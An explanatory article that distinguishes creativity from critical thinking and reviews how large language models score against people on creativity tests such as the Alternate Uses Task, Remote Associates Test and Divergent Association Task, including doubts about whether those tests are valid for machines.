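# Does AI match human creativity and human critical thinking? How the two are distinguished and measured

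## How do creativity and critical thinking differ?

Creativity is the ability to produce something both novel and appropriate to its purpose. Critical thinking is reasoned judgement about what to believe or do, together with the habit of exercising it. Educators want students to learn both, but researchers have mostly studied them separately, creativity mainly in psychology and critical thinking mainly in philosophy and education. Each field has its own definitions and tests. In the 2020s researchers began giving those tests to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and comparing the scores with people's. A separate question is how regular use of these models affects people's own thinking. Selvaraj (2025), in *ChatGPT and Critical Thinking Skills in Higher Education*, found the research on students divided.

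### Novel and appropriate

Most psychologists use what Runco and Jaeger, in 2012, called the standard definition of creativity: an idea must be original and effective. They credited Morris Stein with the first clear statement of it, in 1953. Some definitions replace effectiveness with usefulness, value or appropriateness, but the two-part structure rarely changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains novelty as how uncommon, different or surprising a solution is, and effectiveness as how well it suits the task or how much people value it. Both depend on the time, the culture and the person doing the evaluating. For example, a public bicycle-sharing scheme would have surprised a town council in 1960 but would be familiar to one now. Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, agrees that the two-part definition is by far the most common, but argues for a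 third criterion, modelled on patent law's requirement that an invention not be obvious.

A creative idea must be both novel and appropriate. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Heinen and Johnson showed this. Participants saw a noun and replied with a verb, and raters scored each verb for novelty and appropriateness. Random verbs scored highest on novelty and lowest on appropriateness, common verbs did the reverse, and creative answers fell in between. If the noun were "door", for example, "open" would be appropriate but not novel, and "digest" would be novel but make no sense. "Betray" would be novel and also make sense, since a creaking door can give away a burglar. This matters for testing AI because a test that measures only novelty would reward a program that picks words at random.

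### Skill and disposition

In *Needed*, Robert Ennis (1963), a philosopher who helped shape the field, defined critical thinking narrowly as "the process of correctly assessing statements". According to eCampusOntario's *What Critical Thinking Is*, later writers objected that this left out dispositions and habits of mind. In *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, Ennis (2011) gave his later definition, "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do". He also listed many abilities, such as judging the credibility of a source or spotting an unstated assumption, and fewer dispositions, such as caring whether one's beliefs are true and looking for alternatives to them.

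The other influential definition came from a panel of 46 experts, about half of them philosophers. The philosopher Peter Facione assembled the panel after a committee of the American Philosophical Association asked him in December 1987 to report on the state of the subject. Between February 1988 and November 1989 he put six rounds of questions to its members using the Delphi method, in which the organiser circulates the answers without names so that members respond to arguments and not to reputations. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) gives the resulting definition: critical thinking is "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, and in an explanation of the grounds for the judgement. Those five skills and self-regulation (checking and correcting one's own reasoning) form the core. Over 95% of the panel counted analysis, evaluation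 and inference as core skills, and about 87% counted the other three.

The panel disagreed about whether critical thinking includes character traits. A majority, 61%, held that traits such as inquisitiveness, open-mindedness and willingness to reconsider are part of what "critical thinking" means. They argued that someone who has the skills but habitually fails to use them is not a critical thinker at all. A minority of 30% wanted the term to name only a procedure. They argued that a sophist who uses real skill in argument to deceive is still thinking critically, even if we disapprove of what he does with it. Both groups accepted that the traits describe a *good* critical thinker.

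Much of the disagreement over whether critical thinking includes willingness as well as skill is about the word. Both sides would give the same description of a skilled person who doesn't use the skill, and differ only over whether to call that person a critical thinker. The distinction matters in testing, because an exam that presents an argument and asks for the flaw measures skill but doesn't show whether the candidate would have questioned the same argument in a newspaper. Facione warned that assessing skills alone may give a misleading picture of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* explains that any voluntary act takes both ability and willingness, and that people who habitually jump to conclusions will not think critically about an issue even when they could. Center for Assessment (2021) gives the example of a person who knows how to check whether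 information is true but doesn't bother.

There is good reason to follow the majority and count dispositions as part of critical thinking when assessing a machine. Some scholars doubt that the dispositions have a distinct mental basis, and that doubt is hard to settle for a language model. But the habit of challenging false claims can be measured without settling it, by giving the model a hundred requests that each rest on a false claim and counting how many replies challenge the claim. The result can differ greatly from the model's score on questions that point to the flaw in advance.

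### Guilford's three operations

The vocabulary of creativity testing comes largely from J. P. Guilford, the psychologist whose 1950 address to the American Psychological Association began the modern study of creativity. *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* (Guilford and Hoepfner, 1966) classifies intellectual abilities by the operation a person performs, the kind of content it works on and the form of the result, or product. Five operations, four contents and six products allow for 120 abilities. Three of the operations are relevant to the difference between creativity and critical thinking.

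Divergent production, which psychologists now usually call divergent thinking, generates information from given information with the emphasis on "variety and quantity of output". Psychologists test it with questions that have many answers, such as a request for unusual uses of a common object. Convergent production also generates an answer, but it aims at the single right one or the one that convention accepts as best, and the given information usually determines that answer fully. Evaluation judges whether something that already exists meets a criterion, such as correctness, suitability or adequacy, and produces nothing new.

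Guilford's full model has not held up well. Akarinohon's *J.P. Guilford* summarises a reanalysis in which randomly generated models fitted Guilford's data as well as his own theory did. The boundaries between his operations also look unclear in his own catalogue. For example, one test asks people to list up to six ways of getting a job done, which sounds like divergent production. He and Hoepfner classified it under cognition, their term for understanding, as a measure of sensitivity to what a situation requires. The three operations are still used as names for kinds of task, and they are adequate for that purpose.

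Critical thinking differs from convergent thinking, though readers often confuse them because both seem to be the sober counterpart of brainstorming. Several popular creativity batteries include a convergent test, but none of those tests measures critical thinking. Suppose 40 buses an hour use a lane and each carries 50 people. Anyone who multiplies correctly will find that the lane carries 2,000 people an hour. That calculation takes the 40 and the 50 as given, whereas a critical thinker would ask where the 50 came from, whether somebody counted passengers or only seats, and whether the buses are that full at eleven in the morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly excludes deriving a conclusion from given data by an algorithm from critical thinking. It also excludes accepting the first idea that comes to mind, suspending judgement forever, and criticism driven by a fixed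 ideology.

Guilford's concept of evaluation comes closer to critical thinking as Ennis and Facione understood it, but does not cover all of it. Guilford's evaluator judges by a criterion, whereas Facione's panel also expected a good critical thinker to be reasonable in choosing the criterion. Deduction is one of many critical thinking abilities, and most standard tests include some deduction. A multiple-choice item on such a test has one keyed answer, so it looks convergent, but it tests critical thinking because the candidate has to judge how well the reasons support a claim.

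### One town, two requests

Suppose a town council asks a resident how to cut traffic. She might propose a charge for driving into the centre, staggered school hours, night deliveries for shops, a bus lane on the main road, or a lottery open only to people who leave their cars at home. A psychologist scoring her answers would look at how many there are (called fluency in creativity testing), how unusual each one is, and whether it could plausibly reduce traffic. The lottery would score well on novelty and fairly well on plausibility, while a proposal to paint the road purple would score only on novelty.

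A year later the council announces that the new bus lane has cut traffic by 20%. The same resident now has to decide how far to believe this claim. She would naturally ask what else changed. Perhaps fuel prices rose, or the council did its first count in term time and its second in the holidays. Perhaps roadworks pushed drivers on to another street, or drivers moved there to avoid the narrower road, in which case the town has as many cars as before. Ennis's inventory lists these activities under seeking other possible explanations and planning to control variables.

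She can go beyond asking and estimate the lane's effect. Suppose the main road carried 10,000 vehicles a day before the lane and 8,000 after it, while a similar road across town without a bus lane went from 10,000 to 8,500 over the same period. If traffic on both roads would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage, the main road would have lost 15% of its traffic anyway, and the lane caused only about 5 points of the 20% drop. Comparing with an untreated case is a textbook method, so nothing here is original, but she deserves credit for using it when the council had given her no reason to.

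### Where the two overlap

The example is slightly oversimplified, because the resident did some creative and some critical thinking in both halves. She must have discarded some schemes before offering her list. An inventor who cannot tell a workable idea from a hopeless one fails the second half of the definition of creativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that the maker of a painting, a novel or a mathematical theory needs to appraise the draft critically.

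Her scepticism also depended on invention. The council did not give her a list of rival explanations, so she had to think of the roadworks and the school holidays herself before she could test the claim against them. Facione's panel listed "conjecturing alternatives" among the sub-skills of inference, which means coming up with several ways to resolve a problem or several hypotheses about an event. That description would fit divergent thinking almost as well. Finding counterexamples can also take invention. To refute the claim that wider roads always relieve congestion, somebody has to find or imagine a town where the wider road drew in new drivers.

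The philosopher John Dewey, whose 1910 book *How We Think* influenced most later work on critical thinking, used a student's account of a ferry ride that shows creativity and critical thinking alternating. The student noticed a long white pole with a gilded ball, projecting almost horizontally from the upper deck. He thought at first that it was a flagpole, but it had no pulley or cord, it lay at the wrong angle, and flags flew elsewhere on the boat. He then considered whether it was an ornament, which seemed unlikely because even the tugboats carried such poles, or a wireless terminal, which would be at the highest point, on top of the pilot house. Finally, he supposed that the pole showed the pilot which way the bow was pointing. He accepted this explanation because the pole was lower than the pilot house and would appear, from the wheel, to project far out in front. He needed creativity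 to think of possible purposes and critical thinking to reject the ones that didn't fit.

How much creativity and critical thinking overlap depends on how broadly critical thinking is defined. Some theorists limit it to appraising finished products, others to constructing an answer of one's own, as Dewey's student did, and Ennis and several others include both. Facione's panel treated critical and creative thinking as separate members of a family of related kinds of thinking, and noted that the relationships within this family had not yet been satisfactorily examined. Even under the broad definition, the two are judged by different standards, since a creative idea must be new and workable, while a critical judgement must be supported by the evidence and need not be original. The objection that a sample was too small, for example, is unoriginal but often right. Whether people who are good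 at one tend to be good at the other is an empirical question that definitions can't settle.

### What a language model is

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model on a very large body of text so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* that this objective is awkward for creativity, because it favours typical continuations and the most likely output is rarely the most novel.

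Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. The program divides each candidate's raw score *s* by the temperature *T* before turning scores into probabilities, so the probability of a token is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). For example, if three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance and the last 9% at a temperature of 1. These chances become 87% and 2% at 0.5, and 56% and 15% at 1.5. A higher temperature therefore makes unlikely tokens more probable and the text somewhat less coherent. When Nakajima and colleagues tested several temperatures on a range of models, higher temperatures raised novelty scores for some families of model and lowered them for others.

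After the first stage of training, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning is later training that makes the model follow requests. Developers typically train it on examples of requests with good replies, and often on people's ratings of replies as well. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that this later training and alignment make a model's output more appropriate but less novel.

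An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text by the contexts it appears in. Words from similar contexts get similar lists, so researchers can compute semantic distance, a measure of how far apart two words are in meaning. A common formula is 100 × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 100 when they are at right angles. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "algebra". Much automatic scoring of creativity uses this calculation, and the scores depend partly on which embeddings are used. GloVe, an older, widely used set, tends to exaggerate the distance of rare words. When Nakajima and colleagues rescored the same answers with a newer system, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order.

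### Which people?

The claim that AI matches people also leaves open which people. Most studies compare a model with the average participant, often a student or an online volunteer. Beating that baseline is a real but limited result. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model that scores half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the mean still trails about 31% of people.

Researchers may instead compare the model with the best person in the sample, but the result then depends on the sample size. The top scorer among 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the top scorer among 10,000 is about 3.9 above it, so the same model can beat the best person in a small study and lose to the best person in a large one. The result also depends on the number of attempts, because a model can produce dozens of answers to one question in seconds. Huang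 and colleagues found that the model's lead in originality shrinks as experimenters limit it more strictly to the number of answers a person gives. In most comparisons of divergent thinking in their review, which covers work up to June 2026, the models beat the average person but not the top human performers.

An expert baseline is harder to find for creativity than for critical thinking. Creativity tests may ask people to list uses for a brick, which no one does professionally. The useful experts are novelists, designers and research scientists, whose work takes months and can't be reproduced in a short test. For critical thinking, the baseline could come from auditors, judges and journal referees, who assess claims for a living. Readers who want to give such work to a model need to know how it compares with these experts, not just with undergraduates.

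## How do language models score on tests of human creativity?

Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the leading language models have scored above the average person on most tests of divergent thinking. The size of the lead depends on the test, the scoring and the people in the comparison. Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the most creative people still score higher than the models. Nearly all the evidence comes from four tests that psychologists designed for people.

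### How the four tests work

The Alternate Uses Task (AUT) asks people to think of unusual uses for a common object. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024), people had three minutes to list uses for a fork and another three for a rope, and were told that ideas could be silly or strange as long as they were creative. Psychologists score the answers for fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the number of categories the ideas fall into), elaboration (the amount of detail) and originality. The answer "you could use a fork to knit or as a hair comb" scores 2 for fluency and, by the word count that Hubert and colleagues used, 12 for elaboration.

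Originality is harder to score. Researchers may ask trained raters to grade each use, but raters often disagree. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* (Carolus, Koch and Feng, 2025), agreement among the raters was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Many researchers therefore compute the semantic distance, or difference in meaning, between the object and each use. This method is inexpensive and consistent, but like any measure of novelty alone, it could give a high score to a useless answer, such as "gravy" as a use for a rope. Newer programs learn from human ratings instead. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* that scores from one of these programs, OCSAI, correlate with human ratings at 0.81.

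The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, named after the psychologist E. Paul Torrance, are a longer battery with a verbal and a figural part. The figural part includes unfinished shapes for test-takers to turn into pictures. In one verbal exercise, test-takers list as many consequences as they can of an impossible event, such as people no longer needing sleep. Researchers often use this exercise on its own, calling it the Consequences Task. Trained scorers mark the answers for fluency, flexibility and originality.

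The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick introduced the Remote Associates Test (RAT) in the 1960s. Test-takers see three words and try to find a fourth that links them all. For *dream*, *break* and *light*, the answer is *day*. The score is the number of correct answers. Each item has one accepted answer, chosen by the person who wrote it, so the RAT measures convergent thinking and a correct answer isn't novel.

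The Divergent Association Task (DAT) is the newest of the four. Jay Olson and colleagues published it in 2021. It asks for ten nouns that differ from each other as much as possible in all their meanings and uses, and it rules out proper nouns and technical terms. A program takes the first seven valid words, which leaves room for a few misspellings, and computes the semantic distance for each of the 21 pairs. The score is the average distance:

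DAT = 100 × [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos θ)

Here *n* is the number of words, θ is the angle between two embeddings, as before, and the sum covers every pair once.

In a made-up example, the similarities (cosines) are 0.15 for *tiger* and *teapot*, 0.05 for *tiger* and *justice*, and 0.10 for *teapot* and *justice*. The distances are then 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90, which average 0.90, so the score is 90. If *lion* replaces *justice*, with a similarity of 0.70 to *tiger* and 0.15 to *teapot*, the distances become 0.85, 0.30 and 0.85, and the score falls to about 67. In a full list of seven words, the related pair would be only one of 21 and would lower the score by about three points.

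Most people score between 50 and 100, according to *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick words with opposite meanings, the models' scores fell, because opposites such as *light* and *darkness* have similar embeddings. Telling the models to vary the words' etymology raised their scores.

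### How well the scores predict creativity in people

Psychologists treat divergent thinking as a sign of creative potential, but it correlates only modestly with other measures of creativity. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, cite a 2015 meta-analysis by da Costa and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.27. That was the strongest correlation of any individual trait in the analysis, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people (0.27 squared). If scores follow a bell curve, someone who beats 84% of people on a divergent thinking test would be expected to beat about 61% on the other measure.

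The 0.27 correlation covers divergent thinking tests as a group and creativity measured in several ways, so it doesn't show how well the AUT or the DAT predicts what people go on to achieve. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues support the DAT by citing its agreement with other tests, including the AUT, a version of the RAT, insight puzzles and analytical problems. These tests don't measure achievements such as novels, patents or successful businesses. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a person's creative work, and Hubert and colleagues caution that it would be weaker still for a program that produces nothing until someone prompts it.

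### Results on the Alternate Uses Task

Domanti and colleagues list the early comparisons, which had mixed results. In 2022, Stevenson and colleagues compared GPT-3 with 42 psychology students. The students' uses were more original, while GPT-3's were more useful. In 2023, Haase and Hanel found no overall difference between 100 people and six chatbots, though 9% of the people did better than the chatbots. Also in 2023, Koivisto and Grassini compared 256 people with three chatbots, one of them running GPT-4. The chatbots were more original on average, but the best people equalled or beat them.

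Hubert and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with 151 Americans recruited online. They matched each person with a GPT-4 session that had to give the same number of ideas. GPT-4's average semantic distance was 0.84 for the fork, compared with 0.79 for people. For the rope, it was 0.79 compared with 0.68, a gap of nearly two human standard deviations. GPT-4 also scored higher on the Consequences Task. The researchers noted that they had measured only originality and that GPT-4's ideas might have been much less feasible than people's.

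The September 2026 review by Huang and colleagues puts such results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. A positive value means the model had the higher average.

| Comparison | Measure | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| AUT, GPT-4 and 151 people | Originality | 2.61 |
| Consequences Task, same people | Originality | 1.47 |
| AUT, a second group of people | Originality | 0.70 |
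| Interpreting ambiguous figures, GPT-4 and people | Flexibility | 0.74 |
| Interpreting ambiguous figures, same people | Creativity as raters judged it | −1.31 |
| DAT, GPT-4 and the average person | Semantic distance | 0.52 |
| DAT, GPT-4 and the top half of people | Semantic distance | −0.88 |

The 2.61 comes from Hubert and colleagues' data and somewhat exaggerates GPT-4's lead, because the pooled standard deviation combines the spread of people's scores with GPT-4's much narrower spread. The 0.70 appears to come from Koivisto and Grassini's experiment. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two values differ because the teams controlled the number of answers differently. They say Hubert and colleagues let GPT-4 produce a long list and trimmed it afterwards, which would have given it more chances at a good idea.

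That account doesn't match the original paper, in which the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how many uses to give. Since both teams fixed the number beforehand, comparing the two studies doesn't support the idea that the model's lead shrinks under stricter limits. Answer length may be a better explanation. Koivisto and Grassini limited the chatbots to a few words per use, whereas in the later study GPT-4's uses averaged about 15 words and people's about three. Longer answers may have raised the semantic distance, although neither study isolated the effect of length.

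Time also matters because people, unlike chatbots, spend much of a 30-second limit typing. Koivisto and Grassini had given people 30 seconds per object and told them that quality mattered more than quantity. In January 2024, Carolus and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 native English speakers and the objects rope, box, pencil and candle. Half the people worked under the original conditions. The other half had two minutes per object and were told that both quality and quantity counted. CopyAI and two versions of ChatGPT did the task under both sets of conditions, and Google's Bard did it under the second.

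The chatbots' average answers were more original than the people's under both sets of conditions, whether measured by semantic distance or by human raters. The chatbots' best answers for each object were more original only under the original conditions. With more time and broader instructions, people's best answers improved enough that no significant difference remained, while the chatbots' best answers stayed the same. This is partly because people with more time write down more ideas, and the best of ten ideas is usually better than the best of three, even if the average is no better. In the study, people and chatbots that gave more ideas had better best answers.

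The replication changed both the time limit and the instructions, so it doesn't show which change helped. With 50 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a small one. But the result suggests that the 30-second limit inflated the chatbots' advantage at the top end in 2023.

Later models also scored higher than people on average. Haase and colleagues gave the AUT to 14 models in March 2025 and compared their scores with those of the 151 people in Hubert and colleagues' study. Every model's average fell between the 66th and 78th percentiles of the human scores. GPT-4o scored highest, but not significantly higher than GPT-4 had two years earlier.

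Semantic distance can't show whether the models' ideas work. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) tested this more directly with three tasks that involve combining ideas, and every model's average was above the human average. On the association task, people found a valid connection 22% of the time and the models 59%. On the analogy task, the figures were 33% and 53%. People scored lower mainly because fewer of their connections were valid, so the models' lead there did not come from picking strange words. However, in the test that asks people to say what an unclear drawing might show, GPT-4's interpretations were more varied, but raters judged people's interpretations much more creative (the negative value in the table).

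### Results on the Torrance tests and the RAT

The evidence from the Torrance tests is weaker. In 2023 Guzik and colleagues gave GPT-4 part of the battery, and according to Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, it scored in the top 1% for originality and fluency. But Domanti and colleagues note that the study used only one Torrance task and that its new human sample was 24 undergraduates. A high fluency score also means little for a program that can produce ideas faster than people can write them down.

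Three of the four chatbots that Carolus and colleagues tested on the RAT outscored people by a wide margin. The study gave 30 items to 50 people, with 15 seconds for each item, and ran each chatbot ten times. People solved 13.2 items on average, compared with 24.2 for GPT-4, 23.6 for GPT-3.5, 20.4 for CopyAI and 3.9 for Bard. GPT-4 scored almost the same every time, and the best person solved about as many items as it did on average. The chatbots' advantage was on the medium and hard items, and they did not differ significantly from people on the easy ones.

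The result is plausible, since finding a word that commonly goes with three others is close to what a language model learns in its first stage of training. The items may also have been in the models' training data, since the researchers took them from an existing bank. People might well do better with a minute per item. For these reasons, the RAT is the least informative of the four tests for comparing creativity, though it may measure knowledge of English word pairs.

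### Large comparisons on the DAT

The DAT needs no raters, so researchers can run it on large samples. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues drew 100,000 people from those who had taken the test on its official website. Half were women, five age groups were equally represented, and about 80% lived in the United States, with the rest in four other English-speaking countries. The researchers collected 500 answers from each model, starting a new conversation for every answer, and scored people and models the same way.

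In the main comparison, GPT-4 scored above the human average and Google's Gemini Pro matched that average. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored markedly lower than the original. In a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several scored above the human average. As a control, the researchers asked each model to list ten words without asking that the words be different from one another. Every model scored higher with the real instructions, so the scores reflected the models' response to those instructions and not just the kind of words they tend to produce.

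GPT-4's score rose as the researchers raised its temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 and then to 1.5, where it averaged 85.6 and scored higher than 72% of the people. The paper was published in 2026, but that figure already appears in the 2024 preprint, *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*.

The same team also compared haikus and film synopses by humans and GPT-4, using a score that averages the semantic distance among the words of a text. The human texts scored higher in both genres. The human haikus came from a haiku website, so many of their writers probably had practice, which makes them a harder baseline than the general public who took the DAT.

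Wang, Huang and colleagues' *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (2024) describes a second large study, which later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Another version of the abstract, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports about 10,000 observations of people from varied countries and backgrounds and close to 200,000 answers from models. People and models both averaged about 79, according to *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in the HKU Bulletin, a magazine from the lead author's university. *人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的大规模比较研究* (2025), a notice from a co-author's institute, the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science, reports that people scored slightly higher than the nine models tested.

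Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models more creative, with little success. Telling a model to answer as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs lowered its score. Raising the temperature helped up to a point, beyond which the output became garbled.

One large study found that GPT-4 scored above the human average, while the other found people and models level. Much of the difference comes from what each team chose to report. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues emphasize GPT-4, the best of the models they tested in detail, though their result for Gemini Pro would look level with people too. Wang and colleagues report an average across nine models.

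Scores also depend on which model is tested. GPT-4 averaged 84.56 in Hubert and colleagues' 2023 experiment, while the newer GPT-4o averaged 77.34 when Haase and colleagues tested it in February 2025. In the later study, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and Grok beta beat about 80% of people on average, but a small DeepSeek model beat only 23%. Because models vary this much, a pooled average is a poor guide to how any one of them scores.

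The average human score also varies between samples. It was 76.95 among Hubert and colleagues' 151 participants, about 79 in Wang and colleagues' sample, and 80.86 in a sample of 26,585 people from 159 countries. That range of about four points is larger than GPT-4's lead in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, which was about half a standard deviation, or roughly three points. A model giving the same answers could therefore outscore one sample and only match another. Neither team tested these explanations, but together they are enough to account for the disagreement without an error in either study.

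The sample of 26,585 comes from *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether larger models do better. The researchers collected 700 answers from each of 35 models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scored all ten words instead of the first seven. After they allowed for differences between model families, scores rose by about 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, less than a quarter of the human standard deviation of 6.58. A curve that flattens with size fitted the data better than a straight line.

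The same flattening appeared when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 real films, and it persisted at different temperature settings. Some companies don't publish the size of their models, so the researchers repeated the analysis without OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the flattening remained. The cause is less certain. Later training may favour safe and typical answers, which would fit the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The test may also have a ceiling, because once all ten words are nearly unrelated, a better model can add little more distance between them. A flat curve on the DAT would then show a limit of the test rather than a limit on creativity in general.

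### Do the most creative people still beat every model?

The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, which announced a study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, reported that models "trail highly creative individuals by a significant margin". The claim is based on the average scores of the top half, top quarter and top tenth of people, each of which was higher than the average of any model the researchers listed.

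This comparison favours the people, because the researchers picked the groups by their DAT scores and then compared them on those same scores. Each model's score was the average of all its answers, good and bad. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a model would have to beat 79% of people to match it. GPT-4 at high temperature beat 72%, so it fell short of the top half's average but still beat 22 of every 50 people in the top half. The paper also describes all three groups as "the most creative humans", which is an odd name for a group that includes half the people.

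People who score high on a single sitting have usually also been lucky, so their scores tend to drop when they take the test again. If, for example, two sittings correlated at 0.7, the top half would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean the second time, almost exactly where GPT-4 scored. The top tenth would fall from 1.75 standard deviations above the mean to 1.23, still well ahead of GPT-4. So the top half's lead may come mostly from selecting people by a single score, but the top tenth's lead probably does not.

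The result changes again if the models' answers go through the same selection. Hubert and colleagues report averages and spreads that allow a rough calculation. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the best tenth of GPT-4's lists would average about 90 and the top tenth of their human participants about 88. The top tenth of Zhuo and colleagues' higher-scoring human sample would average about 92, which would put people ahead again. The human figures are probably a little too high, since real scores have a longer tail at the bottom than at the top.

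Selecting a model's best answers in this way is debatable, because a person who scores 92 may have a lasting talent, whereas a model's best list is a lucky sample from one source. But when a program can score the task, a lucky answer is as useful as a talented person's. A user who wants ten unrelated words can ask a model for a hundred lists and keep the highest-scoring one.

Human scores spread more widely than models' scores. HKU Bulletin gives a range of about 35 to 95 for people and 70 to 85 for models. The models' range can hardly cover every answer, because Haase and colleagues' 14 models produced lists from below the 1st percentile of human scores to above the 99th. But in Hubert and colleagues' data, GPT-4's scores also varied less, with a standard deviation half that of the people's. A narrow spread around a good average means few terrible or exceptional answers, so people are more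 likely to score at either extreme.

The AUT evidence on top performers is mixed. Haase and colleagues found that only 3 of 1,061 model responses reached the top tenth of human scores, which they take to mean that people are about 36 times as likely to score that high. However, they asked the models for 100 uses at a time, while people in the baseline gave about seven per object, and the longer lists probably contain more filler. In the replication by Carolus and colleagues, the best people did not beat the best chatbot sessions. The highest semantic distance was 1.11 for people and 1.20 for chatbots, and both reached the maximum rating of 5.

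Domanti and colleagues divided 81 students into a more creative and a less creative group and found that ChatGPT-4o scored between the two in originality. Any model that scores near the human average would fall between them, so the finding is better evidence of how ChatGPT-4o compares with average people than with the most creative people.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that worries about AI replacing creative professionals are premature, but their data can't confirm or refute this. They suggest that the top scorers may include writers and editors, but they had no record of anyone's occupation, and listing ten nouns is very different from writing a publishable story. A fairer test of the claim about top people would select them by an earlier DAT score or by their creative work, then score them on a new attempt at the DAT and compare them with models released after June 2025, the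 latest release date in the study.

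## Do creativity tests measure creativity in a language model?

Every comparison in the previous section assumes that a DAT score of 85 means the same thing for a program as for a person. This is an assumption about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure in the group that takes it. Psychologists establish validity with evidence from that group. If people with high scores also publish more novels or win more design prizes, the test has some validity for people, but that evidence doesn't show that the test is valid for a program.

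*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the digit span test, in which people repeat a string of digits from memory. The test belongs in human intelligence tests because working memory limits how well people reason. A computer can store and repeat a million digits without any reasoning, so its perfect score would not be evidence of intelligence.

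Creativity tests may depend on a human limit in the same way. Someone who has just written "cat" will tend to think of "dog" before "treaty", so a person who names ten unrelated nouns has had to look past the obvious associations. A program might produce an equally good list without that difficulty. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, who ran the 100,000-person study, accept that tests of divergent thinking rest on assumptions about human memory that may not hold for models.

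The evidence that these tests measure creativity is modest even for people. Schapiro's team cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between the DAT and the AUT, and two meta-analyses that put the correlation between the AUT and self-reported creative achievement at 0.17 and 0.22. If the DAT were linked to achievement only through the AUT, its correlation with achievement would be between 0.05 and 0.11, and it would account for at most about 1% of the variation in achievement between people. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because the DAT may pick up something the AUT misses.

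### High scores without creativity

Nakajima and colleagues tested how well a source with no creativity scores on the DAT. They drew 500 lists of ten random nouns from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database of English, and scored them the same way as the answers of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. With Sentence-BERT, the newer embedding system they prefer to GloVe, no model family averaged higher than the random nouns at any temperature.

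The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The DAT's instructions rule out specialised vocabulary, whereas WordNet contains thousands of obscure technical nouns, and the researchers' filter checked only that each word was a single common noun. A model that follows the instructions therefore chooses from a smaller and more familiar vocabulary. Still, a random draw involves no purpose or understanding, so a high DAT score alone can't prove creativity. The test works on people, as far as it does, because people are bad at picking words at random.

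Schapiro's team went further and wrote a short program that beats both people and models. It works from about 42,000 English nouns and their embeddings:

1. It picks the first word at random.
2. For every remaining noun, it computes the average similarity to the words already on the list.
3. It adds the noun with the lowest average and repeats step 2 until the list has ten words.

Suppose the list so far is *teapot* and *treaty*, and take some made-up similarities. *Spoon* has a similarity of 0.60 to the first and 0.04 to the second, an average of 0.32. *Alliance* has 0.02 and 0.58, an average of 0.30. *Glacier* has 0.08 and 0.06, an average of 0.07, so the program adds *glacier*, the word with the lowest average. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it takes the best next step without planning ahead.

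Over 120 runs the program averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the 55 language models in the study and 78.4 for people. The human figure isn't strictly comparable because it uses GloVe embeddings alone, while the other two are averages over three embedding systems. The original DAT researchers published scores without the word lists, so the human answers couldn't be rescored. But the program and the models were scored the same way, and the program's lead over them is more than four times the spread of the models' scores.

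The greedy program chooses words by the same kind of calculation that produces the DAT score. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues point out that a language model can't look up the distances the DAT uses and has to produce its words from quite different internal representations. The program therefore shows that a high score doesn't require creativity, but not that models score highly without it. Schapiro's team lists three possible explanations for a model's high score: a memorised list of distant words, something like the greedy program inside the model, or a general ability to connect distant ideas. Only the last should help the model write a good story, and the score alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

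### Test material in the training data

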